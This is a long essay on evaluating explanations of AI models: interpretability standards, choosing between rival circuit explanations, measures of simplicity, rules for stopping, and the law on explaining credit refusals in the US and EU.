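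These models are tiny, with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, compared with more than 100 million in GPT-2 small. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs on small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. Its explanation allowed shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the bound was close to the true accuracy. Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to show that one explanation improves on another.

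In mid-2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* still described writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposed deriving them from a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared by several layers. Another limit is that a proof of accuracy needs an exact definition of a correct output, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest number but not when it is to write a helpful reply.

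### Making the parts agree with the behaviour

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a standard for the explanation itself, rather than for what it allows someone to prove. Their framework represents a model as a diagram of parts and connections, together with what each part computes. There are then two ways to describe a part, either from its place in the diagram or from its behaviour, and the two descriptions must agree:

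I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here I_S maps a part to its description, ⟦·⟧ maps the part to what it computes, and I_C maps that computation to a description. Suppose a researcher labels a head "copies names" because of its position in a circuit, but tests show that it copies any capitalised word. The explanation fails because the descriptions given by I_S and I_C disagree.

Gauderis and colleagues also require that someone could reconstruct each part's computation from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. Agreement alone is not enough, because "a mathematical function" correctly describes every part. Reconstructing only the final output wouldn't count, so this requirement would distinguish the two loan programs, which have different parts but identical outputs.

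Many explanations may meet the tolerance, and the framework prefers the least complex. Complexity here is a description length, measured in bits. One part of it is objective, namely the cost of writing down the diagram and the numbers in each part. Their example is a classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They charge 8 bits for each number and 16 for each part or connection:

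| Description of the classifier | Parts and connections | Numbers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Three parts, with the colour part also using the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| Three parts, with colour and animal separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The last description is the shortest and also seems the easiest to understand, but shorter descriptions aren't guaranteed to be easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues don't measure how hard a person finds the parts. They expect compression to help because the regularities that a model uses are often ones that people recognise too. That is plausible for animals and colours, but it's hard to know how far it extends. This example is much smaller than even the models in the work on compact proofs, so the framework is still mainly a definition of a good explanation rather than a practical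 test.

### Four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a network's inner workings should meet ordinary scientific standards. A test should be able to show that a claim is false (falsifiability). Repeating the analysis should identify the same mechanism (reproducibility). The claim should also predict how the model will behave in new conditions (predictability). They assessed four common families of methods:

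| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing, which checks what information can be read from a network's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

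None met all three standards. The entries are judgements in a position paper rather than measurements, but evidence supports some of them. For example, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, and the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

The table doesn't include circuits, but the GPT-2 circuit led to one successful prediction. If the model detects the repeated name and avoids predicting it, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives someone the milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John instead caused no such increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit,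 and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

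## Choosing between rival explanations

In 2023, two groups of researchers analyzed the same kind of small neural network and came to different conclusions about how it works. Each group had experiments that seemed to support its conclusion.

The network's task is to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two of them and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that it does this with matrices, which are grids of numbers:

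1. It looks up a matrix for each of the two permutations.
2. It multiplies them. The product is the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. It compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer and gives the highest score to the one that matches.

If the network uses this algorithm, its output scores should follow certain patterns, and two such patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

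Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They think that neurons check simple facts, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place. One permutation moves the card to some place in between, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place that is. The other contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on which place it moves to the fifth. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places are the same. Twenty-five facts of this kind are more than enough to identify any permutation. (A coset, in this example, is the set of permutations that move a given card to a given place.)

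They tested this on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both numbers, which should preserve the cancellation, and fell to 0% when they reversed only one, which should ruin it. They also argued that the patterns in the output scores would appear if the network were just counting how many of these facts were true of each possible answer. Much of the evidence for the matrices therefore fitted their explanation equally well.

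### A third explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* later found that both groups had been right about individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained the multiplication step, and Stander and colleagues hadn't explained why the two numbers nearly cancel only when they should. In the new explanation, the matrices move a small set of points into each other's places, and each neuron's numbers come from the positions of those points. This implies both earlier findings. It also explains why networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

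The paper's compact proofs also supported the new explanation. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee turned out to work differently from the new explanation.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, since the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But the paper also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions therefore support the coset explanation less than they seemed to.

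### Thousands of explanations for one network

This conflict was resolved because the two explanations turned out to be parts of a third. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation at all. They trained a network on the rule behind the earlier payment check, which raises an alarm if the card or the address is foreign but not both. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

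The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. For example, to detect when exactly one of the card and the address is foreign, a network could check that at least one is foreign and then that they aren't both foreign. It could also check for a foreign card with a domestic address and then for the reverse. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out one explanation either. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed the causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

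As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem of multiple interpretations, and neither did preferring the sparsest circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A common test of whether a network implements an algorithm is to look for a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's under which interventions on both have matching effects. Under reasonable assumptions, every network passes this test for every algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The test is therefore informative only if researchers also assume something about how networks store information.

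It's less clear how often large models have this problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a language model can have several faithful circuits for one task that barely overlap. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three language models on two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question often made the model give the answer to the intermediate step instead, which in this example is Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it.

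This is weaker than having two incompatible algorithms, because both subsets might belong to one mechanism. In the loan model, low income and high debt are each enough for a refusal, but they are not rival explanations of the model. A network may also use two methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that networks trained on clock arithmetic sometimes run several algorithms in parallel, so insisting on a single explanation would be a mistake.

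### Kuhn's five virtues

If several explanations pass the tests, the usual advice is to compare their explanatory virtues. The best-known list comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who named five in the 1970s. A good theory is accurate, consistent (both internally and with other accepted theories), broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning it leads to new discoveries.

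Kuhn's main point was that these virtues don't settle the choice, because they are vague and can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy, with the Sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time. Even its simplicity was debatable, because calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, although Copernicus could explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions with one circle per planet where Ptolemy needed two. Two astronomers could therefore accept all five virtues and still reasonably choose different theories.

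### Separate facts and connected facts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with the conflict over permutations and try to make the virtues precise enough to compare explanations of networks. They draw on Kuhn, on Hempel's demand for laws and on two other sources. One is a Bayesian account by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, which divides an explanation's fit to the data into two parts. If E is the explanation and x₁, …, xₙ are the observations, then

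accuracy = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

descriptiveness = Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes all the observations together. Descriptiveness is based on how probable it makes each observation separately, and co-explanation is what the explanation gains by connecting them. Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to the logarithm of accuracy.

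Suppose two colleagues, Dan and Eve, are both late one morning. One explanation is that they take different buses, each of which is late one day in eight. Another is that they take the same bus, which is late one day in eight. With logarithms to base 2, so that the units are bits, the results are:

| | Different buses | Same bus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that Dan is late | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Probability that Eve is late | 1/8 | 1/8 |
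| Accuracy (both are late) | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Descriptiveness | −6 bits | −6 bits |
| Co-explanation | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The explanations account for each person's lateness equally well, but the shared bus makes it eight times as probable that they would all be late together. The bus explanation is also riskier, because this simple version of it would have been refuted if only Dan had been late.

A secret pact to be late together one day in eight would also score 3 bits. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that conspiracy theories often connect facts unusually well, so something else has to count against them, such as their complexity or low prior probability.

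The formula for co-explanation gives a score of zero to any explanation that makes every observation certain, however well it connects them, because all the probabilities are then 1. A theory that deduces the tides and the planets' orbits from one law would get the same score as a list of the observations. This matters for neural networks because their internal computations are normally deterministic, so a perfect explanation would predict them with certainty. The formula seems to measure how well an explanation accounts for coincidences, which is only part of what people mean by unifying facts.

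### Hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 2011 that good explanations are hard to vary. His main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Persephone has to visit Hades, the god of the underworld, once a year, and while she is away her mother, Demeter, is so sad that the world turns cold. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. This is false, since Australia has winter during the Greek summer.

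Deutsch thinks the Persephone myth was a bad explanation even before anyone knew that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Nothing about the seasons requires Persephone, a visit or a sad mother, so a different story about different gods would have explained them equally well. A believer who learned of Australia's opposite seasons could say that Demeter sends the warmth there when she is sad. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be adjusted this way. If one hemisphere leans toward the Sun, the other must lean away, so anyone who accepts this explanation must also accept that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

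Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)

Here k is the explanation's complexity, for instance its length in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, meaning no small edit would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

The formula rejects the myth, as Deutsch would want, because leaving out Hades shortens the story without changing its predictions, which raises hv. But deleting the other characters has the same effect, and someone who kept deleting would end up with something like "Winter comes once a year", which is short and accurate but explains nothing. The formula alone doesn't exclude that sentence, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi can, because they also require a valid explanation to describe causes step by step.

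Ties are also a problem. Replacing Persephone with another goddess whose name is equally long leaves hv unchanged, and Deutsch objects to exactly this freedom. If a local maximum may tie with its neighbours, the formula does not penalise this freedom. If ties are not allowed, the tilt theory fails too, since "leans" can replace "tilts". To apply the formula, someone would first have to decide which edits change the explanation and which change only the wording.

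The two ideas also differ in how much worse a change must make an explanation. An explanation passes the formula's test if no small change would improve it, whereas Deutsch seems to want most changes to ruin it. An explanation that got only slightly worse with every edit would pass the first test and fail the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's written rubric is closer to Deutsch's idea than their formula is, because it tests whether small modifications would significantly reduce performance.

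### Rating the methods

They then assess four methods by how well each takes account of the virtues:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and treats a typical member as standing for the rest | Simplifies the model and can be tested | Doesn't describe causes, and usually isn't very accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Test accuracy and simplicity, and use the same features for many inputs | Easy to vary, because some features barely affect the output and researchers can keep adding more |
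| Circuit analysis | Testable by intervention | Mostly treats each task separately, with few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal explanation to work | Nobody yet knows how to use them on much larger models |

Compact proofs get the best ratings. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper that used them on the permutation networks, so the rating isn't neutral, though anyone can check the reasons for it. The ratings cover methods, not individual explanations, so they don't directly show whether the matrix explanation was better than the coset one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between individual explanations.

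### Testing the explanation of a cancer classifier

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, applied Deutsch's ideas to a model that uses microscope images of tissue to estimate the risk from colorectal cancer. They require an explanation to be open to criticism, hard to vary and independent of anyone's authority. They also want it to predict the model's output. They don't count a heatmap of the important pixels as an explanation, because it is only a measurement.

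Researchers used earlier analyses by the model's developers to formulate an explanation of its risk scores. The explanation predicted higher scores for aggressive tumour tissue and for tumours growing into fat, and lower scores for healthier-looking tissue and for organised groups of immune cells. To test it, they moved a small window across the slides so that one of these features gradually came into view. The score rose when fat cells appeared among the tumour cells, as predicted. But it also rose when healthy glands appeared, and in one example when immune cells did, although such cells often got low scores elsewhere. These unexpected increases showed that the explanation was at least incomplete.

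The explanations were compared by having GPT-4o describe 132 patches of tissue and then use each explanation to predict whether the model's score was high or low. On the scale below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | The 29 with the most extreme scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
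| Tumour cells raise it and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test identified the two deliberately bad explanations but didn't distinguish between the last two. Schirris and colleagues suggest that sorting the scores into high and low was too crude to show the value of the details. They may be right, since fat cells raised one score from 6 to 11 and both count as high. On this evidence alone, though, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula would rank the coarse explanation higher, because it is shorter and fits about as well.

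### Useful or true?

Van Fraassen doubts that explanatory virtues are signs of truth. If two theories fit all the observations equally well, he thinks it can be rational to prefer the more useful one, but its usefulness is no reason to believe it. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adopts this view for AI models. When several accounts fit a model's behaviour, a person may choose whichever best suits the people who need the explanation.

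Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. This definition doesn't show that simplicity is one of them. Fruitfulness is easier to defend, because people can adjust an explanation to fit data they already have, but not data they haven't seen. In 1919, astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun by about as much as Einstein had predicted, and he could not have adjusted his theory to fit their result in advance.

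Van Fraassen's doubts were also mainly about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Researchers can read and change any number in a neural network, so two explanations that agree about its outputs may still disagree about something researchers can check. Such checks helped with the permutation networks, but they help less with Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks, where many of the rival explanations also passed tests of the internal states.

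Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if we only want to predict and control the model. That is reasonable for a single purpose. But rival explanations that have given the same predictions in every test so far may give different predictions for the next intervention, and an engineer who relied on the wrong one could then misjudge what the model will do.

Agreement between different methods might be a better sign of truth than simplicity. Schuster and Boge argue that an explanation is more trustworthy if several methods that are prone to different errors all produce it. They add that the methods could still all be wrong, so each must first give consistent results across relevantly similar cases.

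### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's other objection, from 1989, is that people can only choose among the explanations someone has thought of. The best of these may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is true, they would need a reason to think the true explanation is among the candidates, and comparing the candidates can't give them that reason.

For example, in 2023 there were two explanations of the permutation networks, and both left out essential parts of the mechanism. Even someone who compared their virtues carefully would have chosen an incomplete explanation.

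Peter Lipton replied that van Fraassen can't grant that scientists rank theories reliably and also deny that they have any ability to find true ones. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, so if the rankings are reliable, most of the background must be roughly true. And scientists chose those background theories in the same way, as the best available. This reply is strong for mature sciences but weaker for mechanistic interpretability, which doesn't have much established background theory yet.

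A more modest reply is to accept the best explanation only if it also meets a standard that doesn't depend on its rivals. The compact proofs provided such a standard. A guarantee of 0% suggested that the coset explanation was missing something, whether or not anyone had a better one. Méloux and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they could list all the circuits in their networks and far too many of them were good.

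### Which kind of simplicity?

Someone who decides to prefer the simplest explanation still has to choose a measure, and the measures disagree. Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, describes a patient who is tired and losing weight. Perhaps the patient has insomnia and a poor appetite, for unrelated reasons. Or perhaps the patient has depression, which causes both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The first explanation has fewer causes, two instead of three. The second has fewer *unexplained* causes, one instead of two. (People in the experiments favoured the second kind.)

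The same thing happens with sparse autoencoders. Suppose one describes a network's activity with three features from a dictionary of 1,024, and another uses two from a dictionary of about a million. The second description is simpler if we count features. But identifying a feature takes 10 bits with the small dictionary and 20 with the large one, so the first description is shorter, at 30 bits compared with 40. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure length, partly because counting features encourages researchers to split them into ever narrower ones. They also say that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open problem.

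Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, preferring simpler explanations would need a justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that when a learning method works well, describing its bias as a preference for simplicity can seem to explain its success without explaining it.

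There are two main replies. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends simplicity as a means to an end. Roughly, choosing from a limited range of hypotheses gives better assurance that one that fits the known data will also fit new data, even if the truth is complicated. The other reply, which Lombrozo describes, is that probability theory already penalises hypotheses that are too flexible. Suppose one explanation of a language model implies that it will name one of two people, and another implies that it will name one of ten, including those two, with each person equally likely. If the model names one of the two, that result had a probability of 1/2 under the first explanation and 1/10 under the second, so the evidence favours the first by five to one. This is a good reason to prefer explanations that rule out more, but it favours ones with fewer neurons or shorter descriptions only if they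 are also less flexible.

Sometimes no measure can decide between two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images because the model is symmetrical. Any measure that treats the two sides alike must score them equally, so someone explaining that model can only report both.

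## Deciding that the explanation is finished

After choosing the best available explanation, people still have to decide whether to keep improving it. In principle, they can stop once it answers the question, but it is often unclear how exact the answer has to be. Feeling satisfied with the explanation doesn't help much in judging whether it is finished. In practice, people can decide in advance how much error to accept, weigh the resources more detail would require against those it would save, or stop once the explanation is sufficient for their purpose or meets legal requirements.

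### A set tolerance

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, built a procedure that decides for itself when to stop. It explains formulas found by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits some data. Even a short formula can be hard to read without mathematical training, so a language model puts it into words. The procedure, which they call a refinement loop, works like this:

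1. One language model describes the formula, at first in very little detail.
2. A second language model reads the description and tries to reconstruct the formula from it.
3. A program evaluates both formulas on 200 sample inputs and finds the largest difference between them.
4. If this difference is within the tolerance, the loop stops. If not, the first model writes a more detailed description. The loop gives up after five levels of detail.

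In symbols, the loop stops when

δ = max |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ

where f is the original formula, g is the reconstructed one and τ is the tolerance. Mayrhuber and colleagues set τ at 2% of the standard deviation of the output. They ran the loop 250 times, on formulas for five datasets, and it succeeded in 84% of runs. The successful runs stopped at these levels:

| Level | What the description should cover | Share of successful runs |
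| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The overall trend | 4.8% |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 63.3% |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 15.7% |
| 3 | Curves and interactions | 11.0% |
| 4 | A full mathematical account, term by term | 5.2% |

Most formulas needed only the second-lowest level, which is a little surprising because directions alone can't determine a formula. Someone who knows that a low income raises a refusal score still can't tell whether it does so by 0.3 or 0.5. The descriptions that passed presumably quoted the numbers, in which case "level 1" understates how detailed they were. The second model also had help, because if its first reconstruction was wrong, it could try again after seeing the wrong formula and a diagnosis of the error's size.

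The stopping level also depends on the language models. For four of the five datasets, it varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between runs on different formulas. Both models were versions of the small Llama 3 8B with different instructions, and a more capable model reading the explanations might have needed less detail. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people find the level 1 descriptions useful.

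A more basic limit is that the loop compares the explanation only with the formula, not with the real world. For one dataset, the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data, yet 90% of the runs succeeded. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable because users learn what the model really computes. But a reader who sees "explanation verified" may not realize that a faithful explanation can describe a poor model.

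A good fit can hide a similar problem. Another dataset came from the formula √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), but the program always returned x₁x₂, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The loop explained x₁x₂ successfully every time, but an expert would have learned nothing from it about how x₀ and x₃ mattered.

Anyone who uses this rule also has to choose the tolerance, and there is no special reason to use 2%. Sometimes the choice can be based on what the explanation is for. The invented loan model refuses scores above 0.50, and the closest of its eight scores to that line is 0.65. An explanation that is off by less than 0.15 on every score therefore gets every decision right. The best-fitting weighted sum would pass, since it misses each score by 0.125. A developer trying to find out why a score is 0.90 would need a much smaller tolerance.

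### When more detail costs more than it saves

Another way to decide is to measure an explanation's length and its errors in the same unit. Gauderis and colleagues start from this idea, which comes from the theory of minimum description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The corrections are whatever someone would have to add to the explanation to recover the model's actual behaviour. Both lengths are in bits. If an explanation gives an outcome probability p, that outcome has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which is zero when the outcome was certain and grows as it becomes less likely.

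Suppose a model gives yes-or-no outputs, and a 20-bit explanation predicts them with 90% accuracy. Each correct prediction costs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and each wrong one costs log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per case

A 200-bit explanation predicts every output exactly, so it needs no corrections. Which total is lower depends on the number of cases:

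| Cases | Short explanation | Long explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.5 bits | 200 bits |
| 100 | 66.9 bits | 200 bits |
| 383 | 199.6 bits | 200 bits |
| 384 | 200.1 bits | 200 bits |
| 2,000 | 958.0 bits | 200 bits |

The short explanation has the lower total for up to 383 cases, and the long one does from 384 onwards. The extra 180 bits of detail are therefore worth including for someone with thousands of cases, but not for someone with only one.

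The sum treats all errors alike, which can be a serious fault. The total would be the same whether the 10% of cases that the short explanation gets wrong were scattered at random or included every applicant over 60. The length of an explanation also depends on who is reading it, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. A statistician may need only the sentence "The model is a logistic regression", but most other people would need several paragraphs.

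Gauderis and colleagues themselves prefer a fixed tolerance to the total, because researchers know exactly what a neural network computes, whereas scientists who study noisy data have to trade length against fit. But researchers then have to choose the tolerance. Using the total avoids that choice but requires them to say how many cases matter.

#### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has proposed a similar calculation for explanations of neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives this formula:

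total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the things in the explanation that just happened to be so. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC compares four explanations:

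| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

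With the last pattern included, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so the output must be TRUE and no surprise remains.

The third row shows that it can be a mistake to stop as soon as extra detail brings little benefit. Describing the pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits and reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone could reasonably have stopped there, but the next step improved the total by 84 bits.

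Finding the shortest description of the outputs isn't enough. "Always TRUE" describes all 256 outputs, but it doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. Surprise accounting treats the circuit as given and measures how surprising its behaviour is.

ARC also suggests that the search can stop when the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, since there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other as its negation, so barring a fluke there was no further pattern to find. Nobody has such a simple account of how a trained network came about, so ARC expects that it would have to develop the explanation during training to keep track of how much optimisation had occurred.

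By this standard, an explanation can be finished even if it explains very little. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that ARC wouldn't expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. If a network has memorised some facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation. The table of scores would likewise be a good explanation of a loan program that only looks them up.

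ARC's "heuristic explanations" are weaker than compact proofs. They are based on the presumption that the unexplained part has no further structure until someone points it out, whereas a compact proof must allow for the worst case. The same kind of reasoning suggests that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though no one can prove it. For the small networks that output the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates of accuracy were much closer to the truth than the proved minimums. But a newly discovered pattern can overturn the conclusion, so an explanation of this kind is always provisional.

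It can also be hard to decide how many bits to assign to a pattern. The count was easy for the circuit because each choice had two options. The LessWrong discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* includes an admission that the accounting for many of these arguments is still "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

### Where the law asks no more

Many explanations end because the person giving them has met an obligation. The rules for refusing credit, for example, specify how much the lender has to explain.

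#### United States

A lender in the United States has to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rules, says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

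The lender can't stop explaining too early, though. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it isn't enough to say the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The lender also can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

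The CFPB had also issued two circulars on these notices, one specifically about decisions that use complex algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed its advice on applying the rules to such algorithms, but not the duty to give specific and accurate reasons.

A notice that gives the refused loan applicant only the words "income" and "amount of debt" could well satisfy the law. It would be accurate, but the applicant could still suppose that a better-paid job would solve the problem. The law permits the lender to leave out the information the applicant most needs.

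#### The European Union

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers, so she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise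 and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

So under this judgment an explanation can fail by containing too much. Its purpose is to let people contest an automated decision, and few people could do that using an algorithm they can't follow. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a description of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a description is roughly a counterfactual explanation, and it goes beyond the American list of factors.

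For our applicant, the lender would have to vary income and debt together, because neither change alone leads to approval.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much of it the customer should see. National law can't deny access automatically whenever trade secrets are involved. The same decision may therefore need a far longer explanation for the judge than for the customer.

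The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. An AlgoSoc opinion piece predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

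Article 86 seems to add most where a person makes the final decision. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer bases on a model's output.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out that the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms are high-risk. Article 86 arguably needs only the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already exists, but the amended Act exempts systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless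 their design later changes significantly (public authorities have a separate deadline). So in December 2026, someone refused credit by an automated system in the EU should probably rely on the GDPR.

Legal stopping points can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of explanations. The American circulars were withdrawn and the European rules were delayed by sixteen months, while the explanations lenders could give stayed the same.

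### Three readers of one refusal

The applicant, the developer and the auditor of the invented loan model can each apply all of these rules, with different results. The eight scores cover only changes to income, debt and credit history on this applicant's form, but the lender's applicants differ in other ways too. Suppose that across all of them, the rule "refuse if income is low or debt is high" takes 20 bits and predicts 90% of decisions, while an exact account takes 200 bits.

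| Reader | Set tolerance | Lowest total length | Purpose or law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | No wrong decisions on the eight forms: the 20-bit rule | The 20-bit rule | "Income, amount of debt" in the US; in the EU, perhaps also that both would have had to be different |
| Developer | Every score correct to within 0.01: a formula with an interaction term | The same formula | Whatever part of the program needs fixing |
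| Auditor | At most 1% wrong decisions in 2,000 files: the 200-bit account | The 200-bit account | Enough to decide whether the lender broke the rules |

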